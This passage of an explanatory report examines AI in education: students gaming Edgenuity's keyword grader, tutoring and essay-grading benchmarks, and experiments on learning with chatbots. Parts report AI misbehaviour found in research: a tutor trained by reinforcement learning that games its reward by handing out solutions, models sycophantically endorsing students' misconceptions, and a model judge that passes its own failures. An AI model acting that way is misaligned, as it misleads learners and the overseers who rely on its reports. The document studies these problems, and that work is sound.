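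They tested the idea by adding a list of likely words to the end of each answer, and Lazare began getting perfect scores. Curmudgucation's *A Seventh Grader Kicks Edgenuity's Dumb Robograding Butt* (2020) reproduces one of these answers, about how Constantinople's location made it rich. It begins with two sensible sentences about trade routes and ends with "Profit Diversity Spain Gaul China India Africa."

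The trick worked because of scoring rules that Edgenuity had published on its website. For some questions, an answer with no keywords got zero and an answer with at least one got 100%, as The Independent reported in *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*. For others, the score depended on how many keywords appeared. Under either rule, adding a word can raise a score but never lower it, so a student who doesn't know the answer should list every word that might be relevant. A student who understands the history but explains it in different words could get zero.

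Other students used an even easier method, pasting the question itself into the answer box because it was likely to contain the right words. Two high schoolers told The Verge they did this often, in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams*. One got full credit "pretty much every time" for a semester. Edgenuity said more than 20,000 schools used its product at the time, but nobody knows how many relied on the automatic scores or how many students gamed them.

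Edgenuity replied that the scores were only guidance for teachers and should not replace their grading. Teachers could review and change the scores, but the software saves time only on answers they don't read, and nobody will notice a list of keywords in those. One student told reporters that if teachers were looking at the responses, "they didn't care."

This is a plausible case. Schools got instant grades, and Lazare went from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing," according to his mother. No one later tested whether she was right. He still wrote two full sentences for each answer and usually found his keywords in the assigned article or video, so he may have learned some history. The student who pasted in the question had less reason to read anything.

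Ohio uses a different kind of scoring engine for written answers on its state tests. The Ohio Department of Education's *Machine Scoring FAQs* explains that the state bases the engine on answers that people have already scored. If the engine does not recognize parts of an answer, a human scorer reviews it. Agreement with human scores is still a proxy for the quality of the writing, but a closer one than the presence of a keyword.

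### Wrong targets and ordinary mistakes

Edgenuity's grader followed its published rule. Fixing a bug or adding keywords would not have stopped the trick, because the rule rewarded the presence of words rather than an understanding of history.

404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* (2026) reported, based on internal documents and former employees' accounts, that Alpha's AI was producing faulty lessons. According to the documents, these sometimes did "more harm than good." The reporter, Emanuel Maiberg, also described illogical multiple-choice questions in an interview for WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026).

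Alpha School told WBUR that it "strongly disputes" the report's claims, which it called inaccurate and misleading. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company's learning scientists spend their days looking for weaknesses in the system. The company acknowledges on its website that its technology needs refinement to eliminate AI errors.

A question with no sensible answer is a malfunction. It hurts children whether they are trying to learn or to hit a daily target, and a company that wants them to do either has a reason to fix it. So on the published evidence, the faulty lessons are neither a documented nor a plausible case of unaligned integration. They would become one if Alpha turned out to have put the speed or cost of producing lessons ahead of checking them.

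The two problems can also make each other worse. If a child must finish a set number of lessons before her afternoon is free, a confusing question delays her, and guessing until the software lets her continue may be the quickest way past it. Her record would then show a completed lesson, so the company would be less likely to notice the bad question.

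## Tests of AI tutors and essay graders

A company can check its software for bad questions and other faults before any child uses it. Researchers test chatbots in a similar way, by giving them hundreds of student questions, mistakes or essays and scoring the replies. The tests cost little enough to repeat whenever a new model comes out, and they can show how often a tutor gives away answers or how a grader treats a clumsy sentence. They can't measure how much students learn, because they score only the tool's replies.

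### How training favors a finished answer

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. They start with *pre-training*, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. In *instruction tuning*, it learns to imitate good replies to sample requests. *Preference training* then uses human approval, and in its classic form it has four steps:

1. The chatbot writes two replies to the same request.
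2. A person picks the better one.
3. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from thousands of these choices to score replies by how likely people are to prefer them.
4. The chatbot writes more replies, and the developers adjust it toward the ones that score highest.

The scores are usually set so that if two replies have scores a and b, the chance that a person prefers the first is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a)). Suppose a student asks for help with 3x + 5 = 20, and 70% of raters prefer a full solution to a hint. The solution's score will then be about 0.85 higher than the hint's, and training will make full solutions more common. The raters never see whether the student can solve 4x + 7 = 31 the next day, so the score doesn't depend on it.

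Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) also argue in *The Assistance Dilemma* that training that scores each reply on its own penalizes a tutor's question, because the question may only help the student several turns later. They blame pre-training too, because so much of the text is a question followed by its answer.

Training chatbots on human approval may also teach them to agree with people, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Many researchers have assumed that preference training is the main cause, since raters often like a well-written reply that supports what the user already believes. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' score on each sycophancy test was already at least 92% of their score after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of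 nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

On a test of flattery and validation, the average rate rose most during instruction tuning, from 41–53% to 75–84%. The models were small, and commercial chatbots may differ. But the result suggests that changing how people rate replies isn't enough to make a tutor less agreeable, and that a company may also have to change the sample replies the model imitates.

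### What the tutoring benchmarks score

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Its tasks include solving word problems, finding the first mistake in a student's work and writing the teacher's next reply. An automatic scorer, trained to rate hints and questions above answers, compared each reply with a human teacher's. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in math, solved 88% of the problems, but the scorer rated its replies above the teacher's only 6% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B, a small general model, solved 60% of the problems, and its replies beat the teacher's 64% of the time. Google's tutoring model, LearnLM 1.5 Pro, did well on both, solving 94% of the problems and also beating the teacher's replies 64% of the time.

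Those models are now old, but newer benchmarks also show a gap between solving problems and teaching. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can explain an idea to a confused student, give feedback on her work and offer a hint. Each of the 1,490 examples has its own checklist, and another AI model marks which items a reply satisfies. Important items add 5 points and minor ones add 1, while a serious fault such as giving away the answer subtracts 5. The score is the total divided by the most points a reply could earn. If a checklist has two important items and five minor ones, a reply that satisfies all seven but gives away the answer gets (15 − 5) ÷ 15, or 67%. That is higher than any model's average in the original test, where Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 55.7%.

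Muse Spark has since reached 68.6% on the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *TutorBench*, which lists models up to about the spring of 2026. Most of the other models have improved little. GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scores 56.6%, about the same as GPT-5 from August 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 53.0%, less than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The percentages don't show how often ordinary tutoring goes wrong, because the researchers kept only examples on which at least three of five models had scored below 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the five, so the selection should, if anything, have lowered its score.

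A tutor that always withholds help would score well on some benchmarks but would serve a stuck student badly. *When Help is Unhelpful* (Zhang, Ross and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether the help suits the moment. Experienced math teachers read transcripts of real tutoring sessions and marked points where the tutor should have either given support or asked more of the student. The researchers then had an AI model take over as tutor at 520 of those points for three replies, with another model playing the student.

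A plain prompt contained only a general instruction to use knowledge of great tutoring. A second prompt included guidance on when the models should support a student and when they should challenge her.

| Tutor | Challenged the student when appropriate: plain prompt | With the fuller prompt | Avoided over-helping: plain prompt | With the fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21% | 83% | 46% | 90% |
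| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 65% | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5% | 53% | 17% | 67% |
| Human tutors | 18% | – | 50% | – |

The human tutors' figures are not a standard for good tutoring, because the tutors were volunteers and college students and the teachers had looked for moments that went badly. The low figures for challenging students may also be too low, because the researchers' AI scorer caught only about 55% of the cases in which the teachers had noted a tutor asking more of a student. This matters less when comparing the two prompts, since the same scorer judged both. But the fuller prompt describes much of what the scorer looks for, so part of the improvement may come from matching the scorer's criteria rather than from better tutoring.

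A school that sets up its own tutor can greatly change how it behaves with a few sentences of instruction, but a student who opens an ordinary chatbot at home is unlikely to write such instructions.

Current models seldom give a complete solution when they act as tutors. In 494 simulated conversations, Macina, Kapur and Sachan found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 5% of the time and Gemini 3.6 Flash 7%, as judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a tutor can avoid stating the answer and still do most of the thinking for the student, for example by breaking the problem into many tiny steps. Zhang and colleagues count that as over-helping, which is why their figures are much worse.

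A model's skill at solving problems is therefore a weak guide to its skill at teaching. A company's stronger models often do better than its weaker ones, but with the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 was less likely to challenge students appropriately than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the year before. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also found that leading models did well on tasks with checkable answers but struggled to apply principles of good teaching.

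### When the student is wrong

A good tutor also has to disagree with students when they are wrong. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with short scripted conversations in which a student states a common misconception, gets a reply and then pushes back. The student might say that her notes agree with her, ask the tutor not to tell her she is wrong, or defend the mistake with advanced jargon. Both models gave in about 14% of the time. GPT-5.2 gave in most often when the student appealed to feelings (18%) or to an authority such as her notes (17%), and Claude did so most often when she used jargon (18%).

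The researchers counted only replies that endorsed or seriously blurred the misconception, because tutors sometimes have good reason to soften a correction or follow a teacher's conventions. The conversations were artificial and the student always pushed back, so the rate in ordinary tutoring could be much lower.

However, the AI judges missed some failures. The researchers rechecked 98 replies that both judges had passed and decided that 10 had given in. If the same share held for all the replies that both judges passed, the true rate of giving in would be about 23%. As a judge, GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies. It also missed most of Claude's failures, so it was probably lenient in general. A company that relied on GPT-5.2 to check its tutor would conclude that the tutor almost never gave in.

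AI models can also reject correct work when a student insists that it is wrong. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 engineering problems about the forces in trusses, the triangular frames that support bridges and roofs. The models solved between 64.5% and 97% of the problems and caught at least 90% of the errors that the researchers planted in student work. The researchers then showed them flawless work from a student who insisted that it was wrong because her friends, her professor and the answer key all disagreed with it. On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected the correct work in 1.6% to 50% of cases, depending on the model.

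The best models almost never gave in, so the weakness is not inevitable, but a model's accuracy at solving problems only partly predicted whether it would give in. The researchers didn't test the same flawless work with a neutral question, so some of these models may simply find fault too readily.

### Training a chatbot to teach

Developers can also change what they reward. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by having it tutor another model, Llama-3.1-8B, which played the student. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many approaches and shifts toward those that earn the most reward. After each conversation about a math problem, the simulated student tried the same problem several times, and AI judges decided whether the tutor had taught properly or given away the answer.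 The reward for the conversation was

reward = share of the student's attempts that were correct − λ if any judge objected

where λ (lambda) is a penalty that the researchers choose. Suppose the student gets 95% of its attempts right if the tutor states the answer and 60% right after hints. With no penalty, telling earns 0.95 and hinting 0.60, so the tutor learns to tell. With a penalty of 0.5, telling earns only 0.45 and hinting wins.

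The researchers tested the resulting tutors on 500 new problems:

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate (percentage points) | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with a penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
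| LearnLM 2.0 Flash (Google) | 4.3 | 0.9% |

The tutor trained with no penalty was trained to raise the student's success, and it did so mostly by giving away solutions. This is a clear laboratory example of training a model on a proxy goal. Some tutors trained with a low penalty stopped just short of the answer and left the student a step such as 2 + 3.

As the penalty grew, the student's success generally fell. It's hard to tell how much teaching was lost, because the student could still see the whole conversation when it retried the problem, and some of the 36-point rise came from copying. LearnLM almost never gave away a solution, but its student barely improved, and the researchers suggest that it may withhold too much from students who need direct help.

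Researchers also have to agree on what counts as giving away a solution. In 2026, Macina, Kapur and Sachan measured a rate of 93% for the same untrained Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 29.3% in the earlier study, and 83% for a version trained by the earlier method. They used different conversations and a different judge, and they also counted tutors that left only a trivial step, so rates from different studies aren't comparable.

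Their own method is closer to an unaided test. The simulated student gets a new problem of the same type, with the tutor's messages removed from the conversation, so it can use only what it wrote itself. A tutor that makes a false statement or gives away the solution gets a fixed penalty, however well the student does. The largest model trained this way, with 27 billion parameters (adjustable values), gave away solutions in 9% of conversations, no less often than before training, but it asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often.

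### Is the simulated student a proxy?

Macina, Kapur and Sachan also trained a smaller tutor without the penalty for handing over solutions or making false statements. It handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, about twice as often as the version with the penalty. But the simulated student's gain was almost the same, 0.23 compared with 0.25 on a scale where 1 means every attempt was right. Each version was trained only once. Still, anyone who looked only at the simulated gain would have thought the two tutors equally good, even with a new problem and the tutor's words hidden.

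A simulated student's success is therefore also a proxy for learning. The model playing the student doesn't change during these conversations. It only has more text to work from when it tries the next problem. Unlike a human student, it can't get bored during the lesson or forget it by the following week.

Simulated students may also make unrealistic mistakes. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that their errors can look like an expert's slips when a real learner would have a stable misconception. Zhang and colleagues found in pilot runs that their simulated students succeeded unnaturally often, so the researchers scored only what the tutor did. According to *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), hardly any earlier research had thoroughly checked how closely simulated students resemble real ones.

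A proxy can also cover too short a period. The share of the 27-billion-parameter tutor's teaching moves that asked students to work independently fell to zero. A human tutor gradually withdraws help over many problems so that the student can manage alone, but each training conversation covered only one problem, so withdrawing help in this way earned no reward. A tutor trained like this might help a student with her homework without making her any less reliant on the tutor a month later.

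Training AI tutors with more realistic simulated students may help. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a chess tutor trained with a simulator built to behave like real learners. In a study with people, this tutor did better than one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. The demonstration was small, and chess moves are unusually easy to score.

Real students also decide whether and how to use a tutor. A tutor that passes every test can't help a student who never opens it, or who pastes in an answer from another chatbot. Some students will keep demanding the answer until the tutor gives it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of the research, separates this problem from tutors simply helping too much. A chatbot that does badly on these benchmarks may still help a motivated student, who can ask it to explain one step and then do the next problems herself.

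### Essay graders

In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with students to build the BABEL Generator, which turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense. Commercial grading programs relied on features such as length and vocabulary and could not follow an argument, so they gave its essays high scores. The Educational Testing Service, which uses both its e-rater software and a human grader to score each essay on the GRE graduate admissions test, responded with a filter for such essays, which Cahill, Chodorow and Flor described in 2018. The filter helps catch that kind of nonsense, but it doesn't enable the software to judge whether an unusual argument is good.

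Language models can process the meaning of an essay to some extent, and unlike the older graders, they don't seem to favor long essays especially strongly. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) compares several models with human graders using correlations, where 1 means that two sets of scores rank the essays identically and 0 means no relationship. Human scores had a correlation of 0.73 with essay length, compared with 0.42 for the typical model's scores. The typical model's correlation with the human scores was only 0.53, so ranking the essays by word count would have matched the human graders more closely than the model did.

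That makes agreement with human graders an awkward target. Longer essays may be better because their writers develop their ideas more fully, or human graders may be rewarding length itself. Training an AI grader to match human scores more closely might therefore just teach it to favor longer essays. After the researchers accounted for length, the typical model's correlation with human scores fell to 0.36, so the models were picking up something else that people value, but not much of it.

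*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also found that a model's scores depended less on length than human scores did in one collection of essays, but somewhat more in another. The models in that study tended to grade more harshly than people. If a grader is consistently one point too low, a school can add the point back, but adding points doesn't fix a poor ranking of the essays.

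Bias against certain writing styles is a more serious problem. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two openly available models and found that they marked essays down for informal language and non-native phrasing. They did not do this in math, where "u gotta take away 5" earned as much credit as "subtract 5 from both sides." The two models' overall correlations with human scores were only 0.32 and 0.34. A student still learning English could lose marks on a well-argued essay. Students could also gain marks by having a chatbot polish their sentences without improving their ideas.

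Model graders can also give too few high and low scores. *MAGIC* (2025) reports that a model's scores for GRE essays clustered near the middle of the scale, while human graders used the full range. If a student rewrites a weak essay into a strong one and her score barely changes, she may conclude that the extra work was pointless.

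## Short experiments that test students after the AI is taken away

Researchers have to test real people, not simulated students, to find out how much someone learns with AI. In the usual short experiment, they randomly choose which students may use AI while studying, then give everyone the same test without AI, often within the hour.

The comparison is less reliable if people assigned to work without AI secretly use it. When Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, first tested their experiment on programmers recruited online, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway. In a second trial with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked recordings of participants' screens. Results from a classroom or laboratory, where someone is watching, are easier to trust on this point than results from people working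 alone at home.

### Two chatbots in Turkish math classes

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes the experiment that compared GPT Base with GPT Tutor at a large high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in ninth to eleventh grade took part, in about fifty classes. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

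Each class had four 90-minute sessions that together covered about 15% of the semester's math. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic and worked examples on the board. Students then did practice problems and took a closed-book exam in which every problem resembled one they had just practiced. The practice and exam scores both counted toward their grades. The groups differed only in the practice period. The researchers assigned whole classes, largely by chance, to practice with just their books and notes, with those plus GPT Base, or with those plus GPT Tutor.

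Both chatbots ran on GPT-4 and looked the same to students. GPT Base had hidden instructions to tutor the student and to do what the student asked, so it usually gave the answer on request. GPT Tutor's instructions were to ask for the student's own work first, start with as little help as possible, and never give a full solution. They also included the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

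| Group | Practice score (out of 100) | Change | Unaided exam score (out of 100) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28 | – | 32 | – |
| GPT Base | 42 | +48% | 27 | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | +127% | 32 | not significant |

The exam was hard, so the 17% loss was 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The loss was 3.5 points in the simpler comparison of averages that the researchers had planned in advance. The estimated loss for GPT Tutor was 0.4 points, and the data were consistent with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2.

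GPT Base is a stronger documented case of unaligned integration than Milwaukee's online courses because the experiment shows what caused the loss. Practice scores were an explicit target that counted toward grades, and they rose by almost half while learning fell. GPT Tutor did no measurable harm. Its students learned about as much as students with a textbook, but a school that judged it by practice scores would have thought it had more than doubled what its students could do.

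Students' messages help to explain the loss. In 31% of cases, the first message to GPT Base was a request for the answer, such as "What is the answer?", making this the most common way to start. Many other students pasted in the problem. Students wrote more to GPT Tutor, and more of them offered their own answer or asked for help with a step.

GPT Base was also often wrong. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Two findings suggest that students copied its answers. First, if the main problem were that GPT Base taught bad methods, students should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones it tended to get wrong by faulty reasoning. Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Second, arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as faulty reasoning did, even though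 a student who was following the steps could have caught many of them. Current models would get nearly all of these problems right, so copying would now raise practice scores even more.

The experiment can't show which part of GPT Tutor's instructions prevented the loss. GPT Tutor withheld answers, but it also had the correct solution and a teacher's advice for each problem, which GPT Base lacked. A chatbot that had the teachers' notes but still gave answers might have done better than GPT Base, or it might have made copying even more rewarding.

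The students misjudged how the chatbots affected their learning, so a school could not have relied on asking them. Those with GPT Base did worse on the exam than students without AI, but did not think that they had done worse or learned less. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam, though they hadn't. Both groups said they would give up roughly two to four more minutes of exam time than the control group would to have AI help during the exam.

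### When ordinary ChatGPT helped

Contractor and Reyes found a gain with a chatbot that had no special instructions. In their experiment at Middlebury College in Vermont, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half worked in a room where they could use AI and had a ChatGPT account open on the screen. The others had Google, Wikipedia and the college library.

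On an unaided test immediately afterward, students without AI got 56.3% of the questions right. Students with access scored 7.2 points higher, a gain of 0.28 SD. About a third of them never used the ChatGPT account, and the estimated gain for those who did was 0.41 SD. On an unannounced test a week later, the students with access scored 3.9 points higher, or 0.21 SD. This second result is less certain, because a gap at least that large would appear about 7 times in 100 if access made no difference.

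Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. Both students and proctors reported more rule-breaking in the AI group on the first test. Excluding the students who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 SD. No one broke the rules on the test a week later, so cheating didn't affect that result.

Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, so AI did not help by making students study longer. Students with access to ChatGPT spent slightly less of that time writing and slightly more reading and searching. They most often asked ChatGPT to explain a concept.

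To see whether the way students used AI mattered, the researchers read the chat logs and sorted AI users into those who worked with the AI, those who had it do the work and those who did both:

| How students used AI | Share of AI users | Test at once | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with it | 61% | +0.34 SD | +0.24 SD |
| Did both | 27% | +0.58 SD | +0.28 SD |
| Had it do the work | 9% | +0.29 SD | −0.24 SD |

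The last row covers only 9% of the AI users, about six people, so the fall from +0.29 to −0.24 could easily be chance. Their essay scores fell much further, from 1.5 SD above the control group's to slightly below, but ChatGPT had written most of the first essay, so the drop mainly shows that they no longer had its help. The sorting of users into groups is also uncertain. Contractor and Reyes put 32% of AI users in the group that had AI do the work in a July 2026 version of the study, and 9% in the October version.

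Students also chose how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed from the start. The students who did both are hard to fit into any simple rule, because they had ChatGPT do some of their writing and still had the largest gain on the first test.

Students who had not had access to AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect. Those who had used it guessed 3 points, which was close to the actual effect.

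### Making students wait for the tutor

One possible remedy for students relying on AI too early is to make them read first. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, registered a prediction that this would work before they collected any data. They gave 334 university students in a Berlin laboratory 25 minutes to study an excerpt from an economics textbook. One group had only the text. A second also had a GPT-4-based tutor that drew on the course material, and a third got the same tutor after ten minutes of reading alone. Everyone then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor, and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

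Students who had the tutor from the start scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the text. Students who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, which was not statistically significant. The 0.21 SD gap between full and delayed access is about as uncertain as the Middlebury result after a week. It does not support the idea that more restriction is safer, but it is too uncertain to prove the opposite.

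Students with full access still read the textbook for nearly six minutes on average before sending their first message, and then asked questions gradually, more often toward the end. Students who had to wait sent a burst of messages as soon as the tutor became available. Fischer and colleagues think these students had built up confusion while they waited, while the others could resolve difficulties as they arose and read on with a better understanding.

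Students who had to wait before using the AI tutor gained less than those with full access, but became about as confident in their scores. Students without AI said that someone should read for about 17 minutes on average before turning to the tutor, which would have left only eight minutes with it.

The gains came mainly from students who said they rarely put off important work or who did not mind being bored. Students who disliked boredom gained nothing on average. The study was too small to confirm these differences, but they would make sense if a tutor mainly helps people who would have kept studying anyway.

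This experiment restricted when students could use AI, whereas GPT Tutor restricted what the AI would give them. The Berlin students also had little to gain from using a chatbot as a shortcut, because it could explain the chapter to them but they had no problem set to hand in.

A 2025 experiment by Greg Kestin and colleagues tested a purpose-built AI tutor in a college physics course. Fischer and colleagues cite it among several studies that suggest AI tutoring can improve on traditional ways of studying. Contractor and Reyes point out that the comparison group had active learning in class, where students work on problems instead of mainly listening. This is an unusual comparison, and doing better than active learning is more impressive than doing better than a textbook. But students could choose how long they spent on the material, so any difference between the groups reflects both how well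 the tutor taught and how much time students spent.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured dependence by putting a "skip" button next to every problem. They had American adults work through a series of problems online. Half could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar, which already had the solution to each problem, so they could get it by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning and everyone faced three more problems alone. Participants earned a flat fee even if they answered wrong, so the researchers took skipping as a sign that someone didn't want to try.

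| Experiment | Solved alone: had AI before | Solved alone: never had AI | Skipped: had AI before | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading questions | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 with AI, since people who couldn't do fractions could still pass by using the chatbot's answers. The AI group therefore kept more of its weak members.

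The second experiment fixed this with a short test before anyone had AI. The loss in problem solving shrank to 0.20 SD, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment used reading questions from SAT college admissions practice materials, and both differences were clear again. The evidence is therefore fairly consistent that people solve fewer problems after using AI, but only one of the two better-designed experiments clearly showed that they give up more often.

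In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the AI. The 61% who had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group, which never had AI. This fits the idea that getting answers from the AI causes the harm. But the 37 people who said they had not used the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group, even though both had worked without help. Those 37 must have been better at fractions, more motivated or lucky. People who asked for hints may likewise have differed from people who asked for answers. The three questions at the start showed no significant difference between the groups, but they were probably too few and too easy to reveal one.

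Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. After a chatbot has solved several problems in seconds, a minute of ordinary work may feel slow. People who never struggle through a problem also don't find out that they can. A less worrying explanation is that participants were annoyed to lose a helper they had been told they could use for some of the problems. The researchers tried to account for the change on the screen by giving the control group a sidebar and then removing it, but that sidebar held only worked examples or general advice, which people would miss less than a chatbot.

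The lower solve rates don't necessarily mean that AI damaged anyone's ability. The control group had just practiced on about a dozen fraction problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, and people who copied answers missed that practice. Either way, a student with an exam the next day would be just as unprepared, but missed practice is easier to make up than a lost habit of trying.

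Another study of dependence, the widely known *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, used EEG to record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp while people wrote essays. Its subtitle refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt." Liu and colleagues list it among the studies with small samples. It is also hard to treat a brain recording as evidence of harm, because people can be expected to think less while a tool does part of the job, as they do with a calculator. To show a debt, researchers would need to test enough people later, without the tool, and find that their writing or memory had become worse.

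### Learning to code with an assistant

After solving the cheating problem, Shen and Tamkin ran their main experiment with 52 working programmers. All had used Python for at least a year, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, published a summary of the results.

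The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a gap of 0.74 SD. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could easily be chance. It was not clearer partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing messages to the assistant. Everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four people without it ran out of time on the second, but the group without AI understood more of the code they had written.

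The biggest gap was on questions about finding errors. People who coded by hand ran into more errors and had to fix them, so they had practiced that skill. An assistant that prevents errors makes the work smoother but also removes this practice.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| What the person did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
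|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

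The people in the top and fourth rows all started by having AI write the code, and differed mainly in whether they then tried to understand it. Whether that effort improves scores is worth testing, but two people are too few to establish it. The seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the average person without AI. The people in the bottom row sent many messages and were the slowest, so a teacher can't assume that a long conversation with a chatbot means a student is learning.

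### Why the results differ

The experiments are easier to compare side by side, with the unaided results in standard deviations:

| Experiment | What the AI could do | Reward for the assisted work | Effect on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school math, GPT Base | Solve the practice problems | Part of the grade | −0.19 |
| High school math, GPT Tutor | Give hints | Part of the grade | −0.01 |
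| Unfamiliar topic, ChatGPT | Explain the topic or write the essay | Lottery tickets | +0.28, then +0.21 a week later |
| Economics text, full access | Explain the text | None | +0.34 |
| Economics text, delayed access | Explain the text | None | +0.13 |
| Fractions, improved design | Solve the problems | None | −0.20 |
| Reading questions | Answer the questions | None | −0.42 |
| New coding library | Write the code | None beyond a flat fee | −0.74 |

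Learning fell when the AI could do the work that would have prepared people for the test, and rose when people were trying to understand new material and were then tested on it. A chatbot could write the Middlebury students' essays, but it could also explain gene editing, and most of them used it for explanations. The task therefore matters at least as much as the tool. The Berlin experiment does not show that the same students could safely keep the same tutor open while doing calculus homework.

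The best evidence about the effect of a tool giving away answers comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different ways of using the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six of these, including the one in Turkey. In four, steering students toward doing more of the work themselves raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD, through methods such as a note-taking requirement and a fixed sequence of prompts. In the fifth, a guided tutor did no better than plain ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice reduced the pasting of questions but did not raise exam scores, although similar advice raised them by 0.22 SD elsewhere. Guidance therefore usually helps compared with an answer-giving chatbot, but not necessarily compared with no AI. For example, students who had used GPT Tutor did better than those who had used an answer-giving chatbot, but only about as well as those who had used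 no AI.

The experiments also differed in whether students could finish early. The Berlin students had exactly 25 minutes, and most of the Middlebury students used their full 35. If AI saved them effort on one part of the task, they still had to stay and could spend that effort on another part. The programmers were told to finish as fast as they could, and the online participants could move on as soon as they had an answer. Among Chinese secondary students, too, the loss in exam scores from AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. But the Turkish students also worked in fixed class periods and still did worse after using GPT Base, so a fixed schedule doesn't protect students who spend the time copying.

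Rewards may explain part of that. The Turkish students earned grades for the practice problems, which gave them a reason to get correct answers however they could. The Berlin students earned money only for correct answers on the test. The online participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had no particular reason to copy or to learn. Many of them still asked for the answers, which suggests that people may do so just to save effort.

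Age is a weaker explanation, because adults copied too. The online participants were adults, and the programmers were mostly experienced professionals. The Middlebury students did better than either group, but they were unusually strong students, with an average SAT score of 1386 out of 1600, and they knew someone was watching.

Only the Middlebury experiment tested people again after a delay. The delay matters because an easier way of studying can produce better results at first and worse results later, as in Roediger and Karpicke's memory experiments. The gains in Berlin might have shrunk or vanished by the following week. The losses in the other experiments might also have faded, or they might have grown if the people who did their own work remembered it longer. No one has run an experiment that varies the tool, the time limit, the rewards and the delay separately, so how much each matters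 is still partly guesswork.

### What an hour cannot show

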